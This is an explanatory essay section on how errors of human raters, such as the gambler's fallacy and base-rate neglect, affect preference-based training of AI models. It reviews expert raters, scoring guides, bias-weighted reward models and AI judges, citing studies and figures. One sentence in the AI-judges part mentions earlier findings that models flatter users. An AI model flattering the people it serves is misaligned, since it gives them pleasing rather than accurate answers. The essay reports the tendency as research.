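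Setting targets for groups of people again means choosing between conflicting fairness standards. A developer could make half of all fictional nurses men, or match the real share of men in nursing, and either choice can be defended. The result also depends on how the program counts. Kulkarni and colleagues note that it can compare the target with answers to one request, or with pooled answers to many different requests. Suppose the target is half women, and half the requests are about nurses and half about surgeons. With pooled counts, a model that made every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man would match the target. For decisions such as loans, setting the same target approval rate for every group is demographic parity, which a model can satisfy while approving the wrong applicants.

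Human answers are the most convenient source of targets, and trained models reproduce them well. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on answers to three large surveys. Before training, for three of the models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two answers from people. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models. On programming problems, some models initially gave more varied answers than people and others gave less varied ones, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

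On questions of chance, however, a model that perfectly matched people would fail. It would start with heads too often, alternate too much, favour 7 and neglect base rates. These errors would be smaller than those of many tuned models, but they are the ones the developer had hoped to avoid by not using raters. Where the right probabilities follow from the request, the developer should calculate them, and use human answers as the target only when the question is what people think or do.

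## Expert raters and corrections for rater error

A program can calculate the chance that a patient is ill, but it can't easily judge whether an explanation of that chance is clear and complete. Developers still need human raters for judgements like this. They can look for raters who make fewer mistakes, or keep the ones they have and correct for the mistakes during training.

### Whether experts make the same mistakes

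Training in statistics helps less than one might hope. The 84 people who overestimated the chance of repeating a significant result were professional psychologists. Tversky and Kahneman also gave the Linda problem to doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. The two key statements appeared in a longer list, and 85% of the students ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller, about the same share as among students with no background in statistics.

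Expertise did help when the comparison was easier to see. Only 36% of graduate students with statistical training made the mistake when they rated the two statements in a shorter version of the problem. This is encouraging for preference feedback, because raters usually see both answers side by side.

Doctors have not improved much on the Harvard question about a positive test. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues gave it to 61 doctors and medical students at a Boston hospital. Only 14 got it right, and the most common answer was still 95%. The wording of such questions may matter more than who answers them. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors similar problems. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when the problem used probabilities, but in 46% when it used counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". A developer could easily add such counts to a rating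 form.

Practice with feedback also reduces errors. Allen Neuringer reported in 1986 that students who got repeated feedback from statistical tests learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's random sequences on those tests. But the students were producing sequences, while raters have to make judgments. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested training games and videos about several biases, including representativeness. The games, which gave players personal feedback, reduced bias by about a third immediately and by about a quarter at least two months later. The videos reduced it by about a fifth.

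Training that reduces raters' bias by a third would not be enough for a coin flip. If 55% of raters prefer "heads", such training might lower that share to 53.3%. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal tuned model would then say "heads" 79% of the time instead of 88%. Adding some experts to the pool has a similarly limited effect. To keep the model below 55% heads, no more than about 50.5% of votes could favor "heads", so about nine in ten votes would have to come from people with no bias.

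When raters compare coin sequences, a rule to mark any two sequences of the same length as a tie would arguably help them more than a degree. If the form doesn't allow ties, even a statistician has to choose at random, preferably by flipping a coin.

### Choosing raters by skill

If some raters are better than others, a developer can send each question to the rater most likely to judge it well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this by letting the rationality parameter $\beta$ depend on both the rater and the question. They simulated four raters who compared clips of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Each rater was reliable on only some kinds of clip. The table gives the average final score over five runs, out of a possible 1,000:

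| Who judged each pair | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random rater | 396 | 259 |
| The rater with the highest $\beta$ | 756 | 890 |

The improvement in walking is clear, but the balancing scores varied so much between runs that luck could explain much of the difference. Some pairs combined clips from two different raters' specialities, so no rater could judge them well. Choosing more pairs of similar clips, while still favouring those on which the reward models disagreed, raised the scores slightly, to 794 and 939.

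The program in this experiment was given each rater's true $\beta$, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge no developer would have. Their simulated raters also chose more randomly when they lacked expertise, rather than all making the same mistake, so the experiment doesn't test the method against a bias that raters share.

Later methods try to estimate reliability. Horter and colleagues cite some that vary $\beta$ between raters and others that use signals such as clicks or the time spent on a question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest checking how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions. When raters share an error, however, weighting them by consistency or by agreement with other raters could favor the people who are wrong. For example, a rater who always picks the sequence with more changes would look more consistent than a statistician who chooses at random between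 equally likely sequences.

A safer approach is to mix in questions with known answers. Someone who guesses on 20 two-way questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The questions have to be of the same kind as the ones that matter, since skill at judging summaries is weak evidence of skill at judging risks. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) describes a method that learns which advisers to trust in which situations, but it relies on feedback from the decisions they inform. That would work for forecasts, because their outcomes eventually become known, but no later event shows which of two coin sequences a rater should have preferred.

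### Scoring guides, disagreement and cost

Experts can also write down what a good answer should contain and leave the scoring to others. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI reported that a model applying these criteria agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained a model using scoring guides that models had written with the help of reference answers. The trained model did up to 28% better on *HealthBench* questions than one trained on a judge's overall rating.

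Guides work well for questions about probability. An expert can write once that a good answer puts the chance of illness near 2%, and other experts can check that line before anyone uses it. Thousands of raters then don't have to avoid base-rate neglect on their own. But if the expert writes "95%" and nobody notices, every score will reflect the mistake. A guide also applies to only one answer at a time, so it doesn't help with coin flips.

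Experts often disagree when no calculation can settle the matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. For each question, four researchers individually scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion, barely better than chance, and 68% among revised judgements they were strongly confident in. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

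Baig and colleagues checked each pair of researchers against the other pair, so the improvement did not come simply from two people persuading each other. They reached their final figure of 77% by also dropping comparisons in which the proposals' scores differed by less than two points out of five. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it removes the close comparisons, where a shared error does the most damage.

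Careful expert judgement is expensive. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Even at that speed, a researcher paid $100 an hour would cost about $33 per pair of proposals, or roughly $330,000 for 10,000 pairs. Lambert estimates that an ordinary human judgement costs a dollar or more. If the right answer can be calculated, the expert's time is better spent writing and checking a program to calculate it.

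### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the ordinary raters but reduce the influence of choices that look like the result of a known bias. A language model acting as judge looks at a request and its two answers, and estimates the probability $D$ that a preference for the chosen answer reflects a bias. A formula then converts this estimate into a value of $\beta$ for that choice:

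$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the estimate at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, which gives these values:

| Judge's estimate $D$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |

The reward model then trains with the usual loss, except that each choice has its own $\beta$:

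$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the correct answer scores 1.10 lower than the biased one. If the judge gives the three biased choices an estimate of 0.5 and the correct choice 0.3, the correct answer scores about 2.6 higher, because the correct choice's $\beta$ is about 20 times as large as that of each biased choice.

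$D$ depends on the answer the rater chose, so the method doesn't discard difficult questions altogether. If someone with statistical training gets the Linda problem right, that choice keeps nearly its full weight.

### How well this works

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions. The smaller, from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases. About half the questions concern probability: 40 on base rates, 30 on sample size, 20 on the gambler's fallacy and 15 on the conjunction fallacy. The larger set is from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Without stereotyping, which Horter and colleagues left out, it has about 29,000 tests of 29 biases in management decisions. It includes anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement,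 but not the gambler's fallacy.

Horter and colleagues used simulated raters instead of people. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with one that a biased person would give, and the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model. The table shows how often the tuned model gave the better answer on new questions from the larger set, for three mixtures of labels. The untuned model gave the better answer 42% of the time.

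| Biased labels for each correct one | $\beta$ fixed at 1 | $\beta$ set with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

After ordinary training on labels that favored the worse answer three to one, the model almost never gave the better answer. This is good experimental evidence that reinforcement learning magnifies a lean in the labels, although the lean here was much larger than the five points in the coin example. With the judge's help, the model did better than before tuning, even when five labels in six were wrong. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 46% to 60%, and Mistral showed no significant loss on a test of general truthfulness.

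The evidence on probability is much weaker, because the final test had only 21 questions from the smaller set. If the split kept the original proportions, about two of those concerned the gambler's fallacy. The tuned model answered correctly 49% of the time, compared with about 10% after ordinary training and 41% before any tuning. The improvement over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

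The results depended heavily on the judge. On the larger set, the method raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training for the 21 biases that the judge detected at least 85% of the time. For the four that the judge detected less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. Correcting the judge also required 20 labelled examples of each bias, which Horter and colleagues used to find the biases that it consistently got backwards and reverse its estimates for those.

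### What a lower weight cannot fix

In these simulations, every question had at least one correct label for the reward model to learn from. The method only reduces the weight of wrong votes, so if all the raters make the same mistake, it still favours their answer, with no correct vote to outweigh it.

It can even make matters worse when the judge suspects every vote equally. Suppose 55% of raters prefer "heads", and the judge, unable to tell which votes are biased, gives each of them a $\beta$ of 0.5. The fitted gap in score is then

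$$g = \frac{1}{0.5} \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.40$$

which is twice the gap with $\beta$ at 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters with a low $\beta$ barely notice differences in quality, so a small majority implies a large difference. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal tuned model would say "heads" 98% of the time instead of 88%. In a short training run, the lower $\beta$ would also make each step smaller and might hide this effect. But equal weights certainly don't remove the lean. When Horter and colleagues reduced $\beta$ for whole questions that tend to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4%, about the same as with ordinary training.

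The method has a different problem when two answers are equally good. If 55% of the votes are for "heads", each of them has to count 82% as much as a "tails" vote for the two sides to balance. If the judge halves the weight of the "heads" votes instead, the reward model learns to score "tails" higher. Recording a tie would avoid this.

A developer with a good judge can also take the simpler option of using the judge's verdicts as labels. On the smaller set, GPT-5.2 identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs, while the model tuned with its help did so in only 49%. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of $\beta$, but not with labels from the judge. Keeping the raters' choices makes most sense when they contain information the judge can't supply, such as whether an explanation was helpful.

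### AI judges as substitutes

Models have become much better at spotting textbook errors of probability. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which bias each of their 205 questions was designed to provoke, it named the exact bias 65% of the time and a closely related one another 15% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the easier task of comparing two answers, and it got more than 93% of pairs right for each of the eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy.

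A model that can recognise an error may still make it. GPT-4 answered only 33% of these questions correctly under ordinary instructions. When Zhong and colleagues told it to look for cognitive biases in general, it got 68% right, and when they named the bias in question, 79%. Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 44% to 71% and 80%. The last figure for each model overstates its ability, because naming a bias such as the gambler's fallacy tells the model which error to avoid. Still, a developer who uses an older or smaller model as a judge should probably ask it explicitly about likely biases, not only which answer is better.

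Model judges can also have the biases they are supposed to detect. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. More capable models were not clearly less biased. Together with the earlier findings on typical text and flattery, this suggests that replacing human raters with one model might only replace one shared error with another.

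These tests used written questions, so they don't show whether a judge would consider HHTTTHTHHH as random as HTHHTHTTHT. A developer could test this by showing the judge many pairs of sequences, each in both orders, and counting how often it prefers the one with more switches between heads and tails. Testing this directly is worthwhile because GPT-4o has trouble following probabilities that it can state.

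Models are less reliable judges where even experts have to rely on experience. On the 92 pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE*, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at other work, were near chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The commenter who thought the human raters had been rushed said the models also had little time to think and could not search the web.

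### Telling a mistake from a preference

Correcting for rater error requires distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

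Take a rater who always chooses the coin sequence with more changes. At least four explanations fit:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Frequent changes | Correctly |
| Sequences typical of a fair coin | By mistaking frequent changes for randomness |
| Few changes | By always picking the wrong sequence |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |

All four explanations predict the same vote on every pair, so more votes won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the third, because a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and always chooses badly is about as simple to describe as one who wants $R$ and chooses well. Explanations such as the fourth are simpler still, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. On their account, developers have to add an assumption about what people want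 or how they reason, and can't get that assumption from observation.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two such assumptions. The first was that researchers know what people want in some tasks, and that people make the same kinds of mistake in others. The second was that people choose nearly optimally. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid of squares, some of which gave rewards or penalties. Software had to work out the value of each square from these movements and then plan a route of its own. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that its routes earned, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person:

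| What the software assumed | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67% |
| People make random errors | 80% |
| People choose nearly optimally, with biases to learn | 85–86% |
| People's wants are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |

Learning the biases helped, but the neural network used to learn them introduced its own errors. For people who chose perfectly, an exact method scored 98%, while the learned versions scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues call the results mixed. They also doubt that real people have the same biases in every task. If they are right, a rater's mistakes about coin flips may be a poor guide to the same rater's mistakes about medical risks.

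A correct model of someone's errors can make it easier to infer what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of two drivers who want to go at different speeds. If both plan perfectly, they may merge and stay in the same lane, so their driving does not reveal the difference. If both are short-sighted, the one who likes speed starts to overtake, and an observer who knows they are short-sighted can infer what that driver wants. In simulations, most of the biases tested could make people's wants easier to infer than perfect rationality did. But when the software treated biased people as merely noisy, the usual assumption about raters, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong size still worked better than assuming noise.

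This works only if the person's behaviour varies with what they want. If a rater picks the sequence with more changes both when the user needs a fair draw and when the user needs a believable story, the rater's choices don't show which sequence is better.

Raters might also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can learn which option is best but not how much better it is than the others. That would be enough for most requests, but a fair coin requires equal scores for "heads" and "tails". The observer can also recover the size of the differences under a stronger assumption about how the person learns and chooses. Both results require the person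 to experience the consequences of each choice, which raters who compare coin flips normally don't.

For questions of chance, the missing assumption is often easy to defend. If a user asks for a fair coin, any two sequences of the same length deserve equal scores, so whatever lean remains in the votes is error. A developer could measure it and add it to the formula for raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(c_A - c_B)\big)$$

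Here $c$ is the number of changes in a sequence and $b$ is the raters' bias towards each extra change. If 52% of raters prefer a sequence with one more change, $b$ is 0.08. The developer would estimate $b$ from sequences that should get equal scores, keep it fixed while fitting scores to other answers, and leave it out when the reward model scores new ones. Unlike a lower $\beta$, this corrects for the direction of the error. It works only if raters have the same bias when a sequence is part of a longer answer.

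The assumption is harder to defend when people may really want what they choose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated preferences can be paternalistic, and they limit their method to errors that psychologists have studied for decades. Even then, the same choice can be an error in one request and a preference in another. A novelist may want the sequence with more changes. Most of the people who wanted earlier raffle winners to sit out had seen the odds. If a developer corrected those votes, the model would learn the developer's idea of fairness instead of the voters'.
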